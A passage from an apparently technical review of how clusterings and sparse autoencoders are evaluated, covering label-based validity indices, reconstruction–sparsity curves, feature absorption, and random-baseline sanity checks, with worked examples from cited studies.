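Jeon and colleagues tried to measure how common such mismatches are. An obvious approach is to treat the labels as a partition and score them with an internal index. But the values of ordinary indices also depend on the number of points, dimensions and classes, so a silhouette of 0.4 on one data set may not mean the same as 0.4 on another. The researchers therefore set four requirements for a score that works across data sets:

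- It should not change if someone removes the same share of points from every class.
- It should not change if every distance grows by the same amount, which is roughly what happens as the number of dimensions rises.
- It should not depend on the number of classes.
- It should run from 0 for the worst possible match to 1 for the best.

They then adjusted six existing indices to fit. For the second requirement, they replaced distances with ratios of exponentials, in which any constant $\beta$ added to all the distances $u_k$ cancels out:

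$$\frac{e^{u_j+\beta}}{\sum_k e^{u_k+\beta}} = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}} .$$

For the adjusted Calinski–Harabasz index, they also removed the factor that grows with the number of points, compressed the result with an S-shaped curve, and rescaled it so that random labels score 0. They set the steepness of the curve using the judgements of 34 people who looked at scatterplots and said whether they saw one cluster or more. Finally, they averaged the score over all pairs of classes.

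Jeon and colleagues collected 96 public data sets to test the adjusted indices. Nobody knows how well the labels in these data sets match the true clusters, so the researchers ran nine clustering algorithms on each one and used the highest agreement between any algorithm's clusters and the labels as an estimate. When they measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, the adjusted Calinski–Harabasz index had a rank correlation of 0.85 with this estimate, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary version. The accuracy of the best of eight classifiers also had a correlation of 0.62. A classifier can learn the boundary between two classes that touch, even if they form a single cluster, so labels that are easy to predict may still be poor clusters.

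Neither paper sets a cutoff for a good enough data set, so there is no count of how many qualify. The 2022 paper treats the top 20 of the 96 as the most reliable, and the 2025 paper the top third. For the 2025 paper, the researchers repeatedly drew ten data sets at random and ranked the nine algorithms by their average agreement with the labels. The rankings were more stable when they drew from the top third than from the bottom third or from all 96. DBSCAN came first on the top third but eighth on the full collection. Published comparisons of clustering algorithms have used some of the data sets near the bottom, such as Spambase and Hepatitis.

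The difference in stability is convincing, because the top and bottom thirds are the same size and random draws from them overlap equally often. It is less clear that the ranking on the top third is the right one. A data set gets a high estimate only if at least one of the nine algorithms can recover its labels, so data with real but hard-to-find groups would count as badly labelled. The adjusted index also keeps some of Calinski–Harabasz's bias toward compact groups, and Jeon and colleagues leave clusters of other shapes to future work. The method is also circular, because it uses an internal index to check the labels that researchers use to check internal indices.

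### When several groupings are valid

Even if the labels match groups visible in the data, other groupings may be just as good. In the ALOI photographs, DBSCAN produced two clusters that contained the same three boxes of baking mix. One had 46 photographs of the fronts, and the other had 66 photographs of the backs and sides. The fronts were nearly the same colour, while the backs and sides had different colours. Anyone could describe these clusters in a few words, but if the three products appear in similar proportions in both, the adjusted Rand index for the 112 photographs would be about 0, the same as for a random partition.

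Färber and colleagues conclude that data sets should have several sets of labels, for example for the object, its colour, its shape and the angle of the photograph. They add that an evaluation should consider whether a grouping is trivial. Sorting photographs by whether red is the dominant colour gives a valid grouping, but a fixed rule could do it without any clustering.

Their examples show that a meaningful cluster can get a terrible score, but not how often this happens. DBSCAN found 370 clusters in the photographs, and the researchers describe a handful. People can easily describe a group once they have seen it, so someone who accepts every cluster they can describe will rarely find a bad one. Extra labels guard against this only if someone writes them down before looking at the clusters.

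A few benchmarks now have more than one set of labels. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) uses 57 data sets, eight of which have two or more reference partitions. It compares each clustering with all the available references and keeps the highest score. This is a sensible partial solution because it doesn't penalize an algorithm for finding the second of two known groupings, but it still gives no credit for a good grouping that nobody has listed.

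### Agreement formulas that depend on the labels

The remaining assumption is that the formula for measuring agreement is neutral. Lei, Bezdek and colleagues (2016), in *Ground Truth Bias in External Cluster Validity Indices*, tested this with random partitions of 100,000 points into between 2 and 15 clusters. These partitions had no real connection to the labels, so a neutral index should give them all about the same score, but the plain Rand index did not. Its value rose with the number of clusters when the classes were roughly equal in size and fell when one class contained 80% of the points. The researchers call this ground-truth bias because the direction of the effect depends on the labels.

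The reason is easiest to see by counting pairs. Let $s$ be the share of pairs of points that have the same label, and $t$ the share that are in the same cluster. If the clusters have nothing to do with the labels and the data set is large, the average Rand index is

$$E[R] = st + (1-s)(1-t) = (1-s) + (2s-1)\,t .$$

The term $st$ covers pairs that both partitions put together, and $(1-s)(1-t)$ covers pairs that both keep apart. Splitting the points into more clusters of equal size lowers $t$. If fewer than half of all pairs share a label, the coefficient of $t$, $2s-1$, is negative, so a lower $t$ raises the score. If more than half do, a lower $t$ reduces it. With one large class and four smaller classes of equal size, the effect reverses when the large class has about 69% of the points.

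The table shows the average scores that random partitions into equal clusters would get.

| Labels | Random clusters | Rand | Jaccard | Adjusted Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal classes | 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Five equal classes | 15 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0 |
| One class of 80%, four of 5% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0 |
| One class of 80%, four of 5% | 15 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0 |

A partition with no information can therefore have a Rand index of 0.76. The Jaccard index has a different fault. It falls as the number of clusters rises, whichever labels are used. This may partly explain its high correlation with the Ratkowsky–Lance index in Simpson and colleagues' example, because that index also falls as clusters are added.

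Lei and colleagues tested 26 pair-counting indices in this way and found ground-truth bias in five, the Rand index and four functions of it. The adjusted Rand index was unaffected because it corrects for chance. However, they found another situation in which it did change direction. They gave every candidate partition one correct cluster, containing 20% of the points, and divided the other points at random. When the four remaining classes were similar in size, the calculated adjusted index rose from 0.21 for two clusters to 0.27 for 15. When one of those classes held half of the remaining points, the index fell from 0.28 to 0.23.

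This second result is less damaging because the differences are small. Lumping four classes together is also a different mistake from scattering them at random, so a good index might reasonably score the two differently. Lei and colleagues also caution that partitions from real clustering algorithms may not show the same biases as random ones. Still, these results are a reason to avoid the plain Rand index when the number of clusters varies, and to check how an adjusted index scores deliberately uninformative partitions.

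In *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, Gagolewski (2022) argues for a simpler score than the adjusted Rand index, whose values are hard to put into words. The index's lowest possible value is not fixed at 0, so averages over many data sets are difficult to interpret. The index also gives the same result if the labels and clusters are swapped. Gagolewski sees no need for this symmetry, because the labels are a fixed reference and only the clusters are being tested.

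His alternative pairs each cluster with one class, choosing the pairing that gives the highest score. If $a$ is the average share of a class that ends up in its matching cluster, and there are $k$ classes and $k$ clusters, the score is

$$\mathrm{NCA} = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k} .$$

Normalised clustering accuracy is 1 for a perfect match, and 0 if the algorithm puts everything in one cluster or spreads every class evenly over all the clusters. Suppose one class has 90 points and another has ten, and an algorithm puts all 90 in one cluster with five of the ten, and the other five in a second cluster. The algorithm has placed 95% of the points correctly, the Rand index is 0.90 and the adjusted Rand index is 0.60. Normalised clustering accuracy is 0.50, because the algorithm recovers 100% of the large class and 50% of the small one. The average is 75%, halfway between the 50% an even spread would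 give and a perfect 100%.

This score is easier to explain, but it has no correction for chance, because that correction is incompatible with a fixed score of 0 for the worst cases. Random partitions of a small data set can therefore score slightly above 0. The formula also requires equal numbers of clusters and classes, although Gagolewski proposes extensions for other cases. And it gives every class the same weight, so misplacing five of the 100 points in the example halved the score.

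### Judging a clustering by its purpose

Whether those five points should matter so much depends on what the clustering is for. Losing half of the small class is a serious failure if the class consists of fraudulent payments, but it hardly matters if someone wants a rough summary of what most customers buy.

The statistician Christian Hennig applies the same reasoning to the clusters themselves. In his view, a data set has no single true clustering, because the same data can support several groupings for different purposes. He argues that researchers should first state what kind of clusters their purpose requires, such as groups with small internal distances or groups with clear gaps between them, and can then test which method produces them. The user chooses the criterion, but clustering is not arbitrary, because how well a method meets that criterion is a matter of fact.

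In *Clustering*, Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson (2009) see missing context as the main obstacle to comparing algorithms. By context they mean why someone is clustering the data and what they want to do with the result. In the published version, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue that researchers should always study clustering in the context of its end use and develop different evaluations for different uses. A benchmark that uses the product names as labels for the baking-mix photographs would suit a shop counting its stock, but not someone choosing front views for a catalogue.

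One objection is that clustering has too many uses to test each one. Each test needs a realistic task, a measure of success and often people's time, whereas a computer can compare thousands of partitions with labels in minutes. The results may also be hard to reuse, since an algorithm that works well for a catalogue could fail for a medical study. If every team tested only its own application, researchers would learn little about clustering in general.

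Von Luxburg and colleagues reply that researchers could build a taxonomy of clustering problems, grouping applications that can share an evaluation. They expect this to be more productive than searching for an algorithm that is best in every field. It would considerably reduce the work of evaluation, but only if applications in the same group rank the algorithms in a similar order. Researchers would have to check this on at least a few applications per group before assuming it holds for the rest.

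When the purpose is to recover a known set of categories, agreement with those categories is a test of end use that takes little effort to run. For other purposes, researchers could use labels to find promising methods and run more demanding tests only on those. They would have to be careful about rejecting methods for low agreement, which can result from a mismatch between the labels and the task.

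## Reconstruction and sparsity as internal criteria for learned features

When researchers have no labels, they usually compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by reconstruction and sparsity. Past results from clustering are directly relevant to these internal criteria, because k-means is in effect an SAE with one active latent.

### K-means as an autoencoder with one active latent

A k-means clustering of activations with $k$ centres, $\mathbf{c}_1$ to $\mathbf{c}_k$, can be turned into an SAE whose decoder columns are the centres and whose decoder offset is zero. For each activation, only the latent of the nearest centre fires, with strength 1. The reconstruction is then that centre, and the squared error is the squared distance to it. The sum of these errors over all activations is the SSE.

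The encoder also has the usual form. The squared distance from an activation to centre $i$ is

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c}_i \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 - 2\left(\mathbf{c}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{c}_i \rVert^2\right).$$

The term $\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2$ is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest value in the brackets. An SAE encoder computes these values if row $i$ of its weights is $\mathbf{c}_i$ and the offset for that row is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{c}_i \rVert^2$. The only unusual step is the last, which sets the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0.

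An ordinary SAE with one active latent is slightly more flexible than k-means because how strongly the latent fires can vary. It can rebuild both (3, 4) and (6, 8) with a single direction, while k-means needs two centres. Signal-processing researchers have long known about this relationship, and k-SVD, one of their standard dictionary-learning algorithms, generalises k-means.

Explained variance puts the reconstruction error on a common scale:

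$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t} \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_{t} \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2} ,$$

where $t$ runs over the activations and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is their average. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a method that always returns the average scores 0. For k-means, the top of the fraction is the SSE and the bottom is the SSE plus $B$, the spread between groups. The Calinski–Harabasz index is therefore a rescaled version of explained variance:

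$$\mathrm{CH} = \frac{\mathrm{EV}}{1-\mathrm{EV}} \cdot \frac{N-k}{k-1} .$$

For a fixed number of points and groups, the two scores rank partitions in the same order, so any error in one ranking appears in the other. In the four-point example, the left/right split explains 92% of the variance and the correct partition explains 8%.

### How much variance k-means explains

Stefan Heimersheim tested k-means on activations from two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. With roughly 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, k-means explained between 72% and 87% of the variance. Basic SAEs with the same number of latents did comparably well, though better SAEs often exceeded 90%.

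These are corrected figures. Heimersheim first reported that k-means explained up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents seemed to match. Other researchers then pointed out that he had calculated explained variance differently from the benchmark that supplied the SAE scores. One of them repeated the experiment and got 60% with one formula and 72% with the other, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare unless they use the same formula.

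Heimersheim presents the experiment as a weekend project. The SAEs may have been weak, and a small model may mostly represent individual tokens, which are easy to cluster. He also had no reliable comparison with random data. Another researcher found a similar pattern in a quick test on the larger GPT-2, with about 87% for 3,072 clusters and about 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents.

Heimersheim regards the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. But it weakens the argument that SAEs must have found real structure because they explain so much variance. K-means explains most of that variance while assuming that every activation belongs to a single group, which contradicts the idea that activations are sums of several features. An advocate of SAEs can still point out that the SAE in the GPT-2 test left only 5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 13% for k-means, although it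 used 32 latents per token.

### Where the comparison with clustering breaks down

An activation probably reflects several properties at once, but a clustering puts each item in only one group. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might combine directions for countries, North America, nouns and words starting with C. K-means can represent such a combination only by giving it its own centre. Twenty independent properties can combine in more than a million ways, but a dictionary needs only 20 directions to represent them all. However, SAE users have an extra setting to get right. Besides choosing the number of latents, as they would choose the number of groups in k-means, they must choose how many latents should be active at once.

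Hennig's argument that a data set has no single true clustering also applies less strongly to activations. Later layers of the network compute with activations, so there is a fact about which directions those layers use, and a true dictionary may exist even if nobody has found it. More than one level of detail may still be reasonable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They see no problem in this, since either the pair or a single combined latent could be more useful, depending on the context. Some features may not be single directions, because researchers have found concepts that a network arranges in a circle.

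The most valuable difference is that researchers can intervene on a network. A table of customers doesn't compute anything, so nobody can delete a cluster from it and watch what changes. With an SAE, researchers can set one latent to zero, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic latent. They can also replace whole activations with their reconstructions and let the network carry on from there. If the network then predicts text less well, the reconstruction has lost something that the network was using. The loss increase measures this:

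$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \ln \frac{p_t}{\hat{p}_t} ,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network normally gives to the token that comes next in the text, and $\hat{p}_t$ is the probability it gives when it has to work from the reconstruction. If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.5 to 0.4, that token adds 0.22 to the sum.

The loss increase can reveal small errors that matter for the network's predictions, which explained variance would miss. It is an internal criterion because it needs no labels apart from the text itself, although it also uses later layers of the network, which SAE training normally does not. Both measures compare dictionaries only through their reconstructions, so two dictionaries that reconstruct every activation identically have the same loss increase and explained variance, no matter how differently they divide the activations into latents.

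### The reconstruction–sparsity curve

The usual way to take account of the latents is to count them with L0:

$$\mathrm{L0} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \#\{\, i : f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > 0 \,\} .$$

Training can't reduce L0 directly, because this count changes in whole-number steps and gives no gradient to follow. Penalizing the sum of firing strengths is one substitute. Of two newer designs, BatchTopK keeps only the strongest firings in each batch of activations, so the researcher can set L0 in advance, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets it to zero below that.

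A higher L0 nearly always improves the reconstruction, so researchers train each design at several values of L0, plot error or explained variance against L0, and prefer the design with the better curve.

Judging SAEs by reconstruction error and L0 assumes that, of two SAEs with the same L0, the one with the lower error has better features. It also assumes that any reasonably low L0 is acceptable. The essay *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* argues against the common belief that lowering L0 further just makes fewer latents fire. Both assumptions fail in small examples that can be checked by hand.

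### A worked example of absorption

Suppose that 20% of all tokens come from text about animals, and 5% of all tokens come from text about dogs. The network adds the direction (1, 0) to the activation for animals and (0, 1) for dogs. Text about dogs is also about animals, so the only possible activations are (1, 1) for dogs, (1, 0) for other animals and (0, 0) for everything else.

The true dictionary has a latent for each direction. The animal latent fires on 20% of tokens and the dog latent on 5%, so L0 is 0.25. If we change the dog latent's direction to (1, 1) and change the animal latent's encoder so that it stays silent whenever the dog feature is present, the dog latent reconstructs (1, 1) by itself. The animal latent then fires only on the 15% of tokens about other animals. The reconstruction is still perfect, but L0 falls to 0.20.

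| | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Loss increase | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sparsity penalty, with all directions at length one | $0.25\lambda$ | $0.22\lambda$ |
| Share of animal tokens on which the animal latent fires | 100% | 75% |

The merged dictionary equals or beats the other on every internal criterion in the table, but it has the worse detector. Its animal latent detects every cat and horse but no dogs, so someone who checked it on a sample without dogs would think it was perfect.

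Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature's direction. Anyone who counted a token as positive when either latent fired would still catch every case. But they would first have to know that the dog latent is part of the animal detector, which would be hard to tell from its examples because they would only show text about dogs. A general feature in a real network could have hundreds of specific ones beneath it.

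Chanin and colleagues also prove that there is a smooth path from the true dictionary to the merged one. Let $\delta$ be the amount of the general direction that the specific latent has taken over, from 0 to 1. If both features are present with probability $p_{\text{both}}$, and the general one is present alone with probability $p_{\text{alone}}$, the average penalty is

$$\lambda \left[\, p_{\text{alone}} + (2-\delta)\, p_{\text{both}} \,\right] ,$$

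and the reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$. In the example, the penalty falls steadily from $0.25\lambda$ to $0.20\lambda$. The proof lets directions grow longer than one, which is why it ends slightly below the $0.22\lambda$ in the table. Training moves in small steps that reduce the loss, so it will tend to follow this path. A researcher watching L0 would notice nothing until the end, because the general latent keeps firing on the shared tokens, more and more weakly, until $\delta$ reaches 1.

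### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on artificial activations built from four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When they made one feature fire only together with the most common one, the SAE learned the merged solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

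Absorption was weaker under messier conditions. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but typically at 0.22 instead of 1.00. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67. Removing the sparsity penalty did not eliminate absorption, because a BatchTopK SAE can use only a fixed number of latents, and absorption frees one of them to reduce error elsewhere.

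For real models, the researchers needed a general feature with known answers, so they chose the first letter of a token. They studied Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled activations. They then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each letter's probe.

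No SAE in the collection matched the probes. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be right when they fired but missed many cases, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to catch more cases but were wrong more often. In one SAE with an L0 of 59, a latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases caught, and is low if either is low. The latent did not fire on the token "short", although the probe classified it correctly and the model could spell it.

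Another latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model became much less confident that the word began with S. No other latent had nearly as large an effect. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the latent's direction that matched the probe and repeated the test. This is convincing evidence that the "short" latent carried the general feature on that token.

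To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter fired. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent pointed partly in the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they had trained on two other models. The rate was higher in SAEs that were sparser or had more latents. More latents usually improve the reconstruction at a given L0, so choosing an SAE by the curve can favour those with more absorption.

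The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the general feature or the main latent still fires weakly. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, later extended the measure to include these cases, although Chanin has since found its scores to be noisier than researchers had assumed. However, first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because a token's identity completely determines its first letter, so every latent for a particular word could absorb the first-letter feature. A feature such as deception has no fixed list of more specific features that always imply it, and the partial absorption in the artificial data suggests that a looser relationship does less damage. It is still unknown how often SAEs absorb the features that matter for oversight.

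### Why too low an L0 mixes features

Absorption occurs only when one feature implies another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a more general problem that arises when L0 is too low for the number of features present.

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each fires on 40% of tokens, and on half of those the other fires too. The activation is therefore (1, 0) on 20% of tokens, (0, 1) on 20%, (1, 1) on 20% and (0, 0) on the remaining 40%, with an average of 0.8 features per token. Suppose also that the SAE can use at most one latent per token, which limits L0 to 0.6.

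With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs each feature perfectly when it appears alone but has to leave one out when both are present, for a squared error of 1. The average error over all tokens is 0.20. If the first direction is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the error on (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.04, while the error on (1, 0) rises from 0 to 0.36. The average error falls to 0.08, and explained variance rises from 58% to 83%. L0 is 0.6 in both cases, so the dictionary whose first latent mixes the two features would score better on the reconstruction–sparsity curve.

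Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result for simplified SAEs without offsets. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the average error, because some small change towards mixing features always reduces it. Training would therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there.

The researchers confirmed this on artificial activations with five features, of which two were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They initialized another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. One of the features was positively correlated with the other four, and a little of its direction appeared in each of their latents. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the latents contained a negative amount of that direction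 instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the direction for Harry Potter because the two rarely appear together.

Uncorrelated features did not mix in these experiments, although the proof requires only that features sometimes occur together. The decoder offset may explain the difference. A real SAE can use it to supply the average amount of a missing feature, so mixing reduces the error only if the presence of one feature changes the probability of another. This is true of a great many pairs of features in language.

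A larger experiment used 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average. The researchers trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with the true dictionary under the same limit. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary, even though the SAE's latents were mixtures of features. The true dictionary did worse at every L0 below 11 that they plotted, so a researcher who used the curve to choose between the two in this range would reject the correct dictionary.

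Too high an L0 also produced mixed latents, but many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas none were at 5. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training ended up with the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

These results come from data in which every feature is a single direction and the researchers know how many features are present. They are enough to argue against the curve, because a criterion that rejects the right answer under ideal conditions can't be relied on under worse ones. They don't establish whether the SAEs people use have too low an L0, which would require an estimate of the right L0 for a real model.

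### Looking for the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate relies on the fact that mixing makes latents resemble one another. If many latents contain some of the same common feature, their directions overlap. The researchers therefore average the absolute cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones, over all pairs of the $m$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \right| ,$$

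where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. In the two-feature example, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.6 for the mixed one. It is also higher for the merged dictionary in the absorption example, at 0.71 against 0. To use the score, researchers train SAEs at many values of L0 and look for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the experiment with 50 features, the minimum was at 11, the correct value.

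The results were less clear for language models. In one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a distinct minimum. In a layer of Gemma 2 2B, it rose sharply when L0 was low but was almost flat over a long range above that. In both models the sharp rise began below an L0 of about 200, which was also roughly where the SAEs did best on a benchmark of more than 100 labelled classification tasks, in which a classifier may use only a few latents. Most public SAEs with a recorded L0 are below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that L0 is commonly set too low. They think this could help explain why steering a model by turning up one latent often works poorly, since a mixed latent would add several features at once.

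The agreement with the labelled tasks is the best evidence for the method, because those labels were not used to calculate $c_{\text{dec}}$. But in the first-letter tests on Gemma 2 2B, single latents did best with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and the best value varied from letter to letter. The two studies used different SAEs, and a classifier that uses several latents can compensate for a feature spread across them. Even so, an L0 of 200 is not clearly right for someone who wants to use a single latent as a detector.

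There may be no single right L0, even in principle. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, because a smaller dictionary can't represent the rarer features. In Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs performed better at high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ as one signal among several, more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is far too low than for finding the best one.

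Like the clustering indices, $c_{\text{dec}}$ has a built-in definition of a good result, here nearly perpendicular directions. It is a reasonable way to compare SAEs of the same design and size, but a low value doesn't show that the directions match any features. A network's individual neurons are exactly perpendicular, so they score 0. Random directions average only about 0.02 in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma 2 2B's activations.

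## Comparing learned features with random baselines and repeated training runs

Random directions therefore get close to the best possible $c_{\text{dec}}$, so a low value is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers can measure the chance-level score on any metric by replacing parts of an SAE with random ones and running the usual tests. They can also retrain the SAE from a different random initialization to see whether the same latents reappear. Neither check needs labels, and clustering researchers used versions of both long before SAEs existed.

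### Testing whether there is anything to find

K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, even when the data contain no groups. If the points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, k-means with two groups splits it in the middle and explains 75% of the variance. With $k$ groups it explains $1 - 1/k^2$ of the variance, so ten groups explain 99%.

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, corrects for this. The user runs the same algorithm on artificial data without groups, usually points spread evenly over the same range, and compares the two errors:

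$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = E[\ln \mathrm{SSE}_{\text{ref}}(k)] - \ln \mathrm{SSE}(k) ,$$

where $\mathrm{SSE}_{\text{ref}}$ is the error on the artificial data. Suppose half the points lie evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the rest between 0.9 and 1. With two groups, the error is 25 times smaller than for evenly spread points, which gives a gap of 3.2. A third group raises explained variance slightly, from 99.6% to 99.7%, but the gap falls to 2.9, which correctly favours two.

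The result depends on the choice of artificial data. Points along a diagonal line have no groups, but splitting them reduces the error much more than splitting points that fill a square. Using the square as the reference would therefore lead researchers to find groups that don't exist.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability needs similar comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Testing tens of thousands of latents in an SAE also creates many chances for a coincidence.

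### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined an average of 20 of the 3,200 features. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

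When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common features could occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

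The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They made the features independent of one another, unlike those in a language model, but also tried a benchmark with correlated features. There, a TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 and a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 100 explained almost the same share of the variance (90% and 89%), but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

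### Three autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in the usual way and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and the offsets.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start at random, and training can move each one only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point.
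- **Frozen Encoder:** the patterns to which the latents respond are random and never change. Training adjusts the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing uses one or five latents to classify labelled text, and causal editing tests whether editing latents changes one fact without affecting others.

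| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline comparisons, random baselines score 0.87 against 0.90 for learned features on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The probing baseline is the Frozen Decoder, and the editing baseline is the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The abstract does not name the autointerp baseline, but it is probably the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scores 0.88 in the results section.

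The headline figures thus combine the best results of different baselines, and no single baseline performs about as well as the trained SAE on every metric. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across three layers from two models, with three training runs per version. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Three runs are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as ties. The trained SAEs usually do better, but only slightly on metrics that researchers have used as evidence of meaningful features.

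### How random the baselines are

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is not fully random, because its directions can move partway toward real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a chance of less than $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction, which rules out a close match but not a partial match with a similarity of 0.6.

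Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a feature. Under that limit, the causal editing score was 0.68, compared with about 0.55 when the directions were fixed. Even a small learned component therefore seems to matter for editing.

The two decoder baselines have fully trained encoders, which determine when the latents fire. Autointerp and probing both depend on when latents fire, so high scores on those metrics are less surprising than they first appear. The Frozen Encoder is a stricter test. Roughly 30% of its latents had autointerp scores above 0.7, and its probing accuracy was 0.64, while guessing would give 0.5 on either metric. Selection may explain much of the probing result, because the test picks the best latent from tens of thousands, and some will match a label by coincidence.

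A failed baseline can also show a metric's lowest realistic score. One Frozen Decoder on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.50, but its causal editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at preserving others, so an edit that changes nothing gets about half the maximum score. On that layer, the trained SAE scored only slightly higher than an edit that changes nothing would.

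Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs. If a random version scores nearly as well, the score doesn't show that training found meaningful features, but the trained latents may still be meaningful in ways the metric misses. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, repeating the runs where possible, and looking at the difference on each metric separately. Clearly beating the baselines would be stronger evidence for a new design.

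### Autoencoders trained on random networks

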